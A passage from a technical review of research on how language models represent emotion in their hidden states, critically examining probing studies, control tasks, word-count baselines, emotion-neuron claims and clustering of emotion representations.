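All these accuracies measure agreement with Qwen3-32B, since no human checked the labels. Zhang and Zhong acknowledge that testing Qwen models against Qwen labels is circular. The labels also contain errors. In the example they print to illustrate the models' replies, the user's message "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" is labeled sadness.

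One experiment measured how long a user's emotion stays detectable in a model's hidden states as it replies. Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B wrote replies of up to 512 tokens, and a probe was trained to predict the emotion of the user's message from a position in the reply and the hidden state there. Accuracy fell as the reply went on, but the emotion was still detectable after hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear stayed detectable longer than joy, surprise and disgust.

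There are two simpler explanations for this than an emotional state that the model carries along. At every position, the model can still attend to the user's message. The reply also gives clues, since a long, soothing answer suggests an upset user. Qwen3-32B labelled as angry only 18% of Qwen3-4B's replies to angry messages, so the probe can't have depended on angry replies alone, but it could have learned to recognise soothing ones. Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the text of the reply would show how much the hidden states add.

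### Forecasting how a sentence will end

Gagne and Dayan (2023), in *The Inner Sentiments of a Thought*, used hidden states to predict the sentiment of text that the model hadn't read yet. They ran GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) on two million sentences, mostly from Reddit. Other language models scored each complete sentence on qualities such as valence, which ranged from −1 to 1. Gagne and Dayan then trained a small network to predict this score from the hidden state at every token, including the first.

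A single predicted score would be misleading early in a sentence. If half the sentences that begin "This is the" end near +0.9 and the other half near −0.9, the average is 0, a score that almost none of them have. The network therefore predicts ten quantiles of the final score, at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The 95% quantile is the value that 95% of final scores fall below.

Quantile regression learns these values by penalising errors unequally. For a level α, a prediction q and an actual end score y, the penalty is

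α × (y − q) if y is above q

(1 − α) × (q − y) if y is below q

At α = 0.95, the penalty is 0.95 for predicting one unit too low and 0.05 for predicting one unit too high. If q is raised slightly, the total penalty falls at a rate of 0.95 for every sentence that ends above q and rises at a rate of 0.05 for every sentence that ends below it. These effects cancel when 5% of the sentences end above q and 95% below, because 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.95 × 0.05. The average penalty is therefore lowest at the 95% quantile, although nobody gives the network the right value for any opening. Gagne and Dayan sum the penalties over all ten levels and all tokens, with slight smoothing near zero.

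For valence, the share of end scores below each predicted quantile was within one percentage point of the target on a million new sentences. For determination, admiration, anxiety and annoyance, the largest errors were between two and seven points. A network that ignored the sentence and always predicted the overall distribution of Reddit scores would also pass this test. Gagne and Dayan also ran a test that such a network would fail, comparing predicted and actual distributions for specific openings. For the 1,000 most common openings, the largest error among the quantiles averaged 0.1.

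Small words change the forecasts. The word "but" lowers the predicted valence after a positive opening such as "I'd love to chat", and raises the forecast for determination after "Some days are really hard". Words such as "so" and "extremely" widen the distribution, because a judgement is coming but could still be positive or negative.

A probe that labels a finished sentence can succeed by detecting a word like "wonderful". A probe that forecasts the sentence's sentiment at the word "but" has to use what usually follows such an opening, because the words that will determine the score haven't appeared yet. The language model's training in next-word prediction rewards the same kind of information. A hidden state can therefore be good for forecasting sentiment but poor for summarizing it, as in Donnelly and Roegiest's experiment, where adding the word "Wonderful" made the sentiment probe fail.

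Some of the forecasting skill may come from the small network itself, which could have learned the effect of "but" from its two million training sentences. Training the same network on the words alone, without GPT-2's hidden states, would show how much.

Gagne and Dayan also used the forecasts to control what GPT-2 writes. To generate very negative text, they multiplied the probability of each next word by the share of that word's forecast that fell below the prompt's 5% quantile. Most of the resulting sentences scored below that quantile. Because the method changes only the choice of words, it shows that the forecasts are useful but not whether GPT-2 makes such forecasts itself.

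### From one dataset to another

A probe that works on one dataset may rely on patterns specific to that dataset. Maheswaran and Desarkar tested for this by extracting a direction for each emotion from one dataset and using it on others. To find the direction for anger, for example, they paired each angry text with a text expressing another emotion, subtracted one hidden state from the other, and took the first principal component of these differences. A pair counted as correct if the angry text had the higher projection onto this direction, so random guessing would score 50%.

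Directions extracted from short scenarios written by a language model transferred well in the 8B Llama model. Averaged over the emotions, they got 93% of pairs right on descriptions of real events from crowd-enVENT, the same as directions extracted from crowd-enVENT itself. On the tweets, they got 79% right, while directions extracted from the tweets got 75%. The tweet directions were tested on new pairings of the same tweets used to extract them, whereas the scenario directions were not extracted from any of the texts they were tested on.

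Detecting valence alone would not produce these scores for every emotion. If the partner texts are spread evenly over five other emotions, and valence separates anger only from happiness and surprise, a valence detector would get 70% of the anger pairs right, while the transferred anger direction got 91% on crowd-enVENT. For happiness, however, valence could account for nearly all of the score. The figures are somewhat too high because Maheswaran and Desarkar report the best layer for each emotion and dataset.

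Maheswaran and Desarkar then tested the models on EmoBench, a set of 200 scenarios in which people have mixed or changing emotions, with six possible answers each. The 8B Llama model chose the right answer 26.5% of the time, and 42.5% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Gemma-2-9B scored 43.5% and 45.5%. They conclude that the models represent emotions but can't reason with them well in complex cases. However, they found clear directions only for six basic emotions in simple texts and trained no probes on EmoBench, so the hidden states may not have contained the right answers.

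Some of the errors had little to do with emotion. When the prompt included the correct emotion as a hint after the answer options, the 1B Llama model still chose the right option only 27% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the 8B model.

### When the probe beats the answer

Three things could explain why a probe does better than the model's own answer. The prompt or answer format may elicit the information poorly. The probe may have learned something from its training labels that was not available to the model. Or the hidden states may contain information that the model does not use in its answer.

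Bad elicitation is the easiest to test for. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A linear probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. The margin, which is the model's score for "YES" minus its score for "NO" just before it answers, was always positive, so the model always answered "YES". But the margin was still larger for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one 89% of the time. Moving the cut-off from zero to a value fitted on other problems raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt did about as well.

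Most of the knowledge that seemed hidden was therefore present in the output, but a badly placed threshold obscured it. Although that result came from a logic task, the 1B Llama model's 50% score on film reviews looks like the same failure. Checking that model's margins would show whether it is.

Training on labels matters most when categories overlap. Maheswaran and Desarkar note that the labels in the Emotion dataset come from hashtags, so the boundary between "love" and "joy" depends on how people tag their tweets. A probe can learn this boundary from 6,000 examples, while a prompted model has to infer it without that training. For a fair comparison, a classifier has to be trained on the model's output with the same labels. Meyoyan and Del Corro did this using the scores that the 3B Llama model assigns to every possible next token. Their classifier reached 64.1% on the Emotion dataset,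 compared with 46.5% for Di Palma and colleagues' best prompt, so training on the labels explains a good part of the probes' lead.

Meyoyan and Del Corro's best probe scored another 23.6 points higher, but it could use every token and layer, whereas the output scores come from the last token alone. Di Palma and colleagues' best last-token probe of the same model scored 69.4%. Most of the remaining gap therefore seems to come from information in other tokens, which the model may not have combined in the last token because it wasn't prompted about emotion.

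Two further checks help to measure how much a probe's results depend on its labels. The first tests the probe on a dataset labelled by other people, where having learned the first dataset's labelling conventions doesn't help. The second varies the number of training examples. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), going from 80 to 320 examples per emotion added 4.9 points, with only 0.4 of that coming from the last 80 examples. This suggests that the hidden states already separated most of the categories and the probe had little to learn.

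The probe and the model's answers should also be scored on the same metric. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a 53-point gap in a medical task, where a probe scored 98.2% and the model pointed out 45.1% of hazards. But the first figure measures how well the probe ranks cases, regardless of threshold, while the second is a detection rate at one threshold. Even a very good ranking can give a low detection rate if the threshold is strict. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) has a better design because it compares the accuracy of probe and answer on the same items, chooses the layer on separate items, and checks that random directions score at chance.

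If a probe still performs better after all this, the hidden states probably contain information that the model's answer doesn't reflect. In Villuri and colleagues' experiment, the probe's ranking score for an 8B model was only 0.8 points higher than the margin's. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), which studied true and false statements, attributes many disagreements between probes and answers to different routes of prediction inside the model, and found that combining the two sometimes works better than using either alone.

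To find out whether the model uses the information a probe detects, researchers have to change that information in the hidden state and see whether the model's output changes. For example, they can replace the hidden state's component along the probe's direction with the same component from a text with the opposite label.

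## Whether a probe finds emotion or only emotional words

If a probe trained to detect grief has learned to detect only the word "devastated", then editing the hidden state along the probe's direction tests how the model responds to that word rather than to grief. Researchers who probed language models for grammar met this problem first and developed most of the checks that emotion studies need.

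### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, which means giving every word in a sentence one of 45 labels, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For comparison they invented a control task. Each word in the vocabulary draws one of the 45 labels at random and keeps it wherever it occurs, so if "cat" draws "adverb", the right answer for "cat" is always "adverb". No language model can have learned these labels in training. A probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its label. They then define

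selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model:

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the random one. The 97.3% is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, because a probe that can memorise almost arbitrary labels for words will do well on any hidden state that identifies the word. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compare them to craftspeople because their results depend on their own skill as well as on the material.

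Control tasks can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, which seems to show that the first layer encodes slightly more about grammar. But selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe exploits word identity, which is easier to recover from the first layer because it is closer to the input. An untrained network on top of the same word vectors scored 96.3%, almost as much as the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. The early-layer emotion results of Di Palma and colleagues may also partly reflect word identity.

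Other researchers have objected to the design of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same label in the control task, so the best strategy there is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By selectivity it would be the worst of the probes tested, although the paper's other experiments pointed the other way. Part of the problem is that control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, since the probe needs them to identify the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring instead roughly how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. This number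 is small only if a simple probe learns the labels from few examples.

Low selectivity leaves open whether the probe used the property or something else, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The information may still be present.

A good control tests for the shortcut that the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched in. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by using only their position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main results outperformed this control.

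A probe for emotion may be relying on vocabulary, and shuffling the labels of whole texts does not test for this. In the part-of-speech task, the same words appear in training and testing, so a probe can score well by memorising each word's random label. Whole texts don't recur, so a probe trained on random labels will score at chance on new texts however powerful it is. The control can catch mistakes such as copies of the same text in both sets, but a probe that relies only on words will pass it easily. To test for vocabulary, you need a second classifier whose only input is the words.

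### Information that is there by accident

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the network needs the information the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to classify whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task, and others on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs. A probe then classified the networks' sentence vectors as past or present, where guessing gives 50%. For one of the LSTM designs, the probe was right 82.8% of the time on the networks trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.9% on the others.

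Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When the networks started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63% for both groups. In a last experiment, Ravichander and colleagues had the networks compare strings of letters and inserted the letter "c", which was irrelevant to the task, at random into half of the strings. The probe still detected the letter well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

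Transformers also start from word vectors, so the residual stream could carry some of the vector for "devastated" to a probe at layer 20 even if no earlier layer had used it.

A probe can also rely on a feature that merely correlates with the emotion. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when the concept's own feature already gives 100% accuracy. Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest examples. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, approaches the same maximum-margin boundary if it trains long enough on linearly separable classes.

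For example, suppose the hidden state has a feature e for emotion. Its value is +1 for subtle emotional texts and −1 for their neutral counterparts, and +3 for blunt emotional texts and −3 for their neutral counterparts, so its sign always matches the label. A second feature, m, is +1 if the text mentions a family and −1 if it doesn't. It happens to match the label in the subtle set but is random in the blunt set.

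- A probe that uses e alone has a margin of 1, because the subtle texts lie that far from the boundary.
- A probe that uses (e + m)/√2 gives a subtle emotional text (1 + 1)/√2 ≈ 1.41 and a blunt emotional text without a family (3 − 1)/√2 ≈ 1.41. Its margin is 1.41, and no other weighting does better.

So training gives families as much weight as emotion, although they add nothing to accuracy. Changing the type of probe is unlikely to help. The researcher needs texts in which families, and any other features the probe might use, are unrelated to the label. Mixing the two also undermines any later attempt to delete emotion, because deleting the probe's direction removes some of the information about families and leaves some of the information about emotion. In the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, repeated deletion of this kind could remove so much information that a classifier for a different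 task did no better than chance.

Yonatan Belinkov's review of probing, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), cites Pareto probing, which weighs a probe's accuracy against its complexity. It also cites amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Kumar and colleagues warn that amnesic probing has the same faults as the probe it starts from.

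### Emotional words in emotional texts

Keeman (2026) argues in *Whether, Not Which* that every earlier study of emotion inside language models used texts with explicit emotion words. A probe that labels "I was devastated by the loss" as sadness may have detected the writer's situation or only the word "devastated", and its accuracy would be the same either way.

A probe can also rely on words that suggest an emotion without naming it. In EmpatheticDialogues, one person wrote "Passing of my mother" under the label "devastated", and another wrote "A tornado came through my area last week" under "terrified". Neither text names a feeling, but "passing" and "tornado" predict the label almost as well as an emotion word would. A study can therefore rule out reliance on emotion words without ruling out reliance on other individual words.

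The standard check is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only which words a text contains, not their order. Sentiment researchers had used this kind of classifier for years, and it sometimes outperformed their neural networks.

The transformer studies of emotion mostly made other comparisons. Di Palma and colleagues compared their probes with prompting and a fine-tuned DeBERTa, and Zhang and Zhong compared theirs with prompting. But a prompted or fine-tuned model can use emotion words just as a probe can, so these comparisons don't show whether the probes relied on them. Gagne and Dayan had no version of their forecasting network that received only the words. Tak and colleagues used crowd-enVENT, one of the collections that Keeman criticises. They found that attention in the middle layers consistently goes to emotionally loaded words, which would happen whether the model was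 working out the emotion or only retrieving the word.

### "Emotion neurons"

The confound is easiest to see in a study of single units. In *Do Large Language Models Have "Emotion Neurons"?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) searched the feed-forward layers of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama for units that respond to one emotion. They used about 294,000 short dialogues written by another language model, which was told to convey one of six emotions vividly in each.

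For each neuron they counted the share of tokens on which it fires in dialogues of each emotion. They rescaled the six shares to add up to one, giving p₁ to p₆, and computed the entropy

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₆ log p₆)

H is zero for a neuron that fires for only one emotion and highest (1.79, using natural logarithms) for a neuron that fires equally for all six. The 1% of neurons with the lowest H counted as emotion neurons. The 8B model had between 1,070 (surprise) and 1,882 (anger) of them per emotion.

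This score favours neurons that detect single words, because it does not account for how often a neuron fires. A neuron that responds only to "disgusting" might fire on one token in 200 in disgusted dialogues and never in the others, which gives it a perfect score of zero. A neuron that tracks the mood of the whole conversation might fire on 30% of tokens in disgusted dialogues and 10% in all the others. Its H would be 1.67, close to the maximum, so the method would probably not select it.

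Lee and colleagues also switched the neurons off and asked the models to name the emotion in new dialogues. Switching off the disgust neurons cut the 8B model's accuracy on disgust from 96.11% to 37.22%, and switching off the surprise neurons cut the 70B model's accuracy on surprise from 93.17% to 73.83%. But the 8B model recognised happiness about as well without its happiness neurons and anger slightly better without its anger neurons, and the 70B model's accuracy on disgust barely changed without its disgust neurons. Lee and colleagues attributed this to other neurons taking over.

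They report no test in which they switched off the same number of random neurons, and no word-based baseline. The large drops make it likely that some of these neurons help the models name an emotion. But neurons that detect the word "disgusting" would also help with that in dialogues where people often say "disgusting".

Probes may rely on emotional words more for some emotions than for others. In *Lost in Activations*, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) studied a multilingual model they had trained to classify emotions. A few neurons stood out for sadness, while the response to joy was spread over many. They suggest that people express sadness in more direct and uniform words. If they are right, an apparent sadness neuron is more likely than an apparent joy neuron to be responding to words rather than emotion. However, they only measured activity and did not delete any neurons to test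 their effect.

### Counting words on ten emotions

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West ran a word-based baseline and a random-label control in *From Encoding to Generation*. They took 400 situation descriptions for each of ten EmpatheticDialogues emotions, trained on 3,200 and tested on the other 800. Their probes used hidden states from a 3B Llama model, averaged over all tokens.

| Classifier | Accuracy on new texts (%) |
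|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| Probe on the token embeddings | 54.5 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 54.6 |
| Probe on layer 11, the best layer | 63.6 |

TF-IDF counts each word in a text and gives less weight to words that occur in many texts, so "tornado" counts for more than "the". Token embeddings are the vectors a model starts with, before any layer combines information from different words. They reflect which words resemble each other, but averaging them discards word order.

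Probes trained on shuffled labels scored at chance, as expected when texts don't recur. The comparison with the two word-based classifiers is much more informative. The best probe beats guessing by 53.6 points, while the word-count classifier beats guessing by 44.6. Word counts therefore don't account for 9.0 points, or 17% of the probe's margin over guessing. With 800 test texts, that gap is too large to be luck.

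Vocabulary is enough to account for the other 83% of what the probe finds, as the word counts show, but the layer-11 probe could be reaching many of the same answers in another way. The 17% might also be too high, since a better word-based classifier, such as one that also counts pairs of words, might close some of the gap. The token embeddings give the figure some support, because they add a language model's knowledge of similar words and still score within 0.1 points of plain counting. The rise in accuracy to 63.6% therefore seems to come from the layers that combine the words.

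The comparison for single pairs of emotions, where guessing gives 50%, shows where the extra accuracy comes from:

| Pair | Probe (%) | Word counts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid or terrified | 60.3 | 61.4 |
| Angry or furious | 60.9 | 57.2 |
| Devastated or sad | 75.5 | 66.7 |
| Lonely or furious | 98.8 | 92.7 |
| Furious or grateful | 98.0 | 87.5 |

A probe on hidden states improves most on word counts when the emotions are very different. Word counts confuse fury with gratitude in one text out of eight, while the probe confuses them in one out of fifty. For "afraid" and "terrified", the probe does no better than word counts, and neither method does much better than guessing. The texts may not contain the difference, because the people who wrote them started from an emotion word that someone else had chosen. Researchers who claim that a model distinguishes shades of fear would need to show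 that a probe beats word counts on pairs like this one.

### Stories without emotion words

Keeman, a clinical psychologist, changed the texts instead. He wrote 96 short third-person stories, twelve for each of eight emotions, without emotion words or descriptions of inner states. One begins with a kitchen table set for two, where one plate is untouched and a man's photo stands beside a small urn. He also wrote 96 neutral texts on the same topics and, for comparison, took 80 texts with explicit emotion words from crowd-enVENT. He ran all the texts through Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 9 billion, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

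His measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen emotional text higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and no threshold is needed. For eight emotions, researchers usually compute an AUROC for each emotion against the rest and average them.

The probes scored 0.999 or 1.000 in all six models at telling the emotional stories from the neutral texts. On the eight emotions, they scored 0.999 or 1.000 when the texts contained emotion words and 0.933 to 0.989 when they did not. Scores fell by 4.6% and 6.6% in the two small models and by 1.1% to 1.9% in the larger ones.

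Keeman compares the eight-way AUROC scores with a chance level of 12.5%, which applies to accuracy; chance for AUROC is 0.5. Measured from 0.5, the 1B instruction-tuned model lost about 13% of its advantage over guessing, and the 9B base model lost about 2%. The loss is therefore larger than the quoted "1 to 7%", but still modest.

These results rule out the simplest version of the confound, that the probe only detects the names of emotions, because such a probe would fail on stories that contain none. The most convincing evidence comes from Keeman training probes on one collection and testing them on the other. Probes trained on the crowd-enVENT texts scored 0.81 to 0.94 on the eight emotions in his stories, and probes trained on the stories scored 0.92 to 0.96 on crowd-enVENT. Different people wrote the two collections, in different styles, so a quirk of one author can't explain the transfer.

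The perfect score for emotional against neutral text has no such support, because it rests on 192 texts by one man. In a space of 2,048 or more dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups of 96 points, so only its performance on new texts counts. A perfect score on new texts shows that the two groups differ consistently, but Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe can use a different distinction from the one its trainer intended. Keeman himself describes the neutral texts as flat and procedural next to the stories, and no other clinician checked either set.

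He ran some extra controls:

- To check that the probe wasn't detecting vivid writing, he wrote 24 vivid neutral texts about such things as watchmaking, cave formations and the calibration of a spectrometer. The probe gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, against 0.999 for the stories, and it put none of them above 0.5.
- Each text had followed two worked examples that did contain emotion words. Without the examples, the emotional-or-neutral score was still 1.000 and the eight-way score was 0.938 instead of 0.934.
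- Each emotion appeared in three kinds of situation, so that he could test whether stories about the same emotion resemble each other across topics. None of 48 tests was significant after correction for their number. He estimates that they had only a 20–40% chance of detecting effects of the size he saw, so this control settles nothing.

The first two used only the 1B instruction-tuned model. The vivid texts make it unlikely that the probe responds to rich description. But they contain no conflicts between people, no danger and nothing at stake for anyone, so a probe that responded to people in trouble would pass the test too. Whether that counts as detecting emotion depends partly on how emotion is defined.

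The largest gap is that Keeman reports no word-count classifier trained on his stories, of the kind Bollepally and her colleagues used for their own texts. He did check the stories against fixed lists of about 20 to 25 words per emotion and 35 each for positive and negative, and most contained no emotion words. But if "urn" appears in a few of the grief stories, a classifier will learn to associate it with grief, even though it is on no list of emotion words. The probes reached their perfect score within the first 9–38% of the layers, which is about what one would expect if they relied largely on single words, although it would also happen if the task were just very easy.

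Keeman concludes that models have two separate mechanisms, one that detects emotion and one that identifies which emotion it is, and that only the second depends on emotion words. The probe scores alone are not enough to establish this, because the two-way task is so easy for the probes that their score stays at the maximum, which can hide a real loss. He also cites patching experiments, which are a different kind of evidence.

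### Matched pairs in AIPsy-Affect

Keeman's next paper, *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), addresses some of this by releasing 480 texts, but it reports no new model results. The collection has 192 emotional stories covering eight emotions in six kinds of situation, each with its own neutral counterpart. It also includes 48 stories of moderate intensity and 48 vivid neutral texts.

In one pair, a father looks at the statement for his daughter's college fund. In the emotional version, the balance is zero and his brother's signature is on six withdrawals. In the neutral version, the balance has grown by four percent and the brother merely co-signed the account when they opened it. The two texts have the same people and objects, and they are 82 and 81 words long. By Kumar and colleagues' argument, this kind of design is needed because a probe cannot succeed on it by detecting families or money.

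Keeman tested the texts with three existing tools. The first, VADER, is a word list that scores how positive or negative a text is. It rated the emotional stories as clearly more negative than their neutral twins. Keeman reports U = 11,500.5, which counts the pairs of one emotional and one neutral text in which the emotional one scored higher. Across all 192 × 192 = 36,864 pairs, the emotional text therefore scored lower in about 69%. This means that a word list not fitted to these stories reaches an AUROC of 0.69.

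None of the strongly positive or negative words behind this result, such as "wrong", "death" and "died", names an emotion. Keeman adds that VADER gets the kind of emotion wrong, since it scores the amazement stories as negative and the rage stories as slightly positive. That is a good argument that VADER's word list can't sort the eight emotions, but it doesn't help with the two-way question, where it only matters that the words differ.

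The second tool, a dictionary that links words to emotions, found slightly fewer emotion-related words in the stories (6.0%) than in the neutral twins (7.1%). The third was a small transformer trained on GoEmotions. It rated the stories as more emotional than their twins, with an AUROC of 0.73, but named the right emotion for only 5.2% of the stories, against 82.5% for texts with emotion words. It labeled most of the stories as disgust. This shows that one ordinary emotion classifier relies heavily on emotion words. The words of the stories may still contain clues to the emotion that this classifier missed because, unlike the probes in the earlier paper, it had never trained on the stories.

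The collection still comes from one author, and Keeman lists other weaknesses. The stories meant to evoke loathing may contain phrases associated with disgust, and the stories about admiration and amazement may be more interesting than the ones they are paired with. But the matched pairs make the missing test easy to run. Someone could train a word-count classifier on five of the six kinds of situation, test it on the sixth, and do the same with a probe. If the classifier scores near VADER's 0.69 while the probe stays near 1, vocabulary can explain only a small part of what the probe finds.

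## The arrangement of emotions inside the model

To learn which emotions a model stores close together, and which differences between them are largest, researchers treat hidden states as points in space. They work out how the points for different emotions lie relative to one another and compare this arrangement with how people rate or group emotions. A probe shows only whether hidden states contain a label that a researcher chose in advance, so it can't reveal the arrangement.

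### From hidden states to a map

Most of these studies average the hidden states of all the texts that share an emotion label. The result is the emotion's centroid, in which much of what differs from text to text cancels out. With 28 emotions, this leaves 28 points in a space of thousands of dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds a few axes that capture most of their spread:

1. Subtract the average of all the points, so that the cloud is centred on zero.
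2. Find the direction along which the points spread out most. This is the first principal component.
3. Among the directions at right angles to it, find the one with the most remaining spread, and repeat.

Researchers then look at which emotions lie at each end of an axis, or correlate the emotions' positions along it with human ratings. Psychologists have collected ratings of valence and arousal for thousands of words.

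Clustering sorts the points into groups instead. In k-means, the most common method, the researcher picks a number of groups k and the computer places k centres at random. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. One way to choose k is the silhouette score. For each point, it is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other points in the same cluster and b the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. Values near 1 mean tight, well-separated clusters.

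Both methods pick up whatever varies most, whether or not it is related to emotion. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *VAST*, found an extreme case in the hidden states of GPT-2. In the top layer, 8 of the 768 coordinates make up more than 80% of a hidden state's length, and they seem to hold grammatical information that helps predict the next word. The valence of words in that layer had a correlation of only 0.32 with human ratings, which rose to 0.76 after Wolfe and Caliskan removed the eight largest principal components.

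### Valence and the other axes

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, avoided this problem by using a synthetic collection of neutral sentences rewritten in several emotional versions, so that the texts differ mainly in emotion. They averaged each text's hidden states over its tokens and extracted the principal components. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first component runs from anger and fear to happiness, surprise and excitement, which looks like valence. The researchers interpret the next three as dominance (a sense of control), approach versus avoidance, and arousal.

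Only the first interpretation is convincing. Reichman and colleagues named the axes by the order of the emotions along them rather than by correlating them with ratings, and happiness and fear lie towards opposite ends of all four. With so few emotions, several names will fit almost any order. The order along the first axis is stable across layers (average rank correlation 0.87), but some stability is likely anyway because each layer only adds to the residual stream.

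The researchers also scored single neurons by their highest activation in each text. On average, 75% of the neurons in a layer separated a basic emotion from all the others with an AUROC above 0.9. Text length needs to be checked as a possible reason for this high share, because a neuron's highest activation tends to be larger in a longer text.

Reichman and colleagues tested whether the arrangement holds for text written by people, using eight datasets that included tweets, news headlines, old German plays and Hindi short stories. Their abstract mentions five languages, but the datasets they list cover English and five others. The emotion centroids pointed in similar directions to those from synthetic text, with average cosines of 0.83 to 0.94 (1 means the same direction). These cosines are hard to interpret without the cosines between different emotions, because hidden states can share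 a large common component. For example, any two words have a cosine above 0.99 in GPT-2's top layer, according to earlier work that Wolfe and Caliskan cite.

Linear probes in the synthetic emotion space classified 39–47% of the human-written texts correctly on average, above chance, so some emotional information carries over. Distances between texts carry over less well, and about half the layers of the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model distorted them severely. Reichman and colleagues therefore claim that the directions are shared, but not that the geometry is identical.

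Arousal is harder to find than valence, and its measurement depends more on the choice of texts. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* compares emotion vectors from stories written by Gemma with those from stories written by Apertus. In both models, the correlation between the second axis and arousal was more than twice as high with Gemma's stories. A weak arousal axis may therefore mean only that the stories varied little in arousal.

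### Two large groups and many small differences

Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, clustered hidden states without emotion labels. They gave 36,308 GoEmotions comments to seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, asked for the emotion, and recorded the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They then ran k-means on these states with every k from 2 to 35.

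In all seven models, the silhouette score was highest for two clusters, which largely separated positive comments from negative ones. Matching each cluster to one sentiment gave 78–84% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Neutral and ambiguous comments did not fit this division neatly.

Yet linear probes on the same hidden states recovered much finer categories. Iyer and colleagues report macro F1, which combines the share of a label's cases that the probe finds with the share of its guesses that are right, and counts rare labels as much as common ones. Across all 28 labels, the probes scored 0.36 to 0.40, while random guessing would score below 0.04. The models' own answers scored at most 0.29, even when the prompt listed the labels.

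The two results are compatible because clustering depends on the largest distances, while a probe can weight a small difference heavily. Suppose positive and negative texts lie 10 units apart along one axis, fear and anger lie 1 unit apart along another, and individual texts vary by about 0.2 units. Two-way clustering will split the texts by valence, but a probe that uses only the second axis will distinguish fear from anger about 99% of the time.

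The clusters also show the finer structure. When the comments were grouped into 28 clusters, those with different labels from the same family, such as fear and nervousness, shared a cluster about twice as often as those from different families. Iyer and colleagues call the overall pattern "overcompression", but they measure it against the GoEmotions labels, not against human perception. People also find some of these labels hard to tell apart, and the annotators agreed relatively little on nervousness.

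The clustering results also depend on the method. The family pattern was much less consistent with another clustering procedure. In the 1B Llama model, averaging over the comment's tokens instead of using the last position cut the clusters' agreement with the 28 labels from 0.171 to 0.045, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Di Palma and colleagues had found that pooling tokens helps probes, so a choice that helps probing can make clustering much worse.

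Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, also found broad families with narrower emotions inside them, but they measured output probabilities, not hidden states. They took 5,000 situations written by GPT-4o, added "The emotion in this sentence is", and recorded the probability that the model gave to each of 135 emotion words. For each pair of words a and b, they multiplied the two probabilities in every sentence and added up the products to get C(a, b). Emotion b becomes the parent of emotion a if

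C(a, b) / total(a) > t  and  C(a, b) / total(b) < C(a, b) / total(a)

where t is a threshold and total(a) is the sum of C(a, i) over all emotions i. "Joy" becomes the parent of "optimism" if the model usually gives "joy" a high probability when it gives "optimism" one, but less so the other way round.

The second condition compares two fractions with the same numerator, so it holds whenever total(b) is larger than total(a) or, roughly, whenever the model gives word b more probability overall. Common words will therefore tend to end up above rare ones, whether or not they name a more general emotion.

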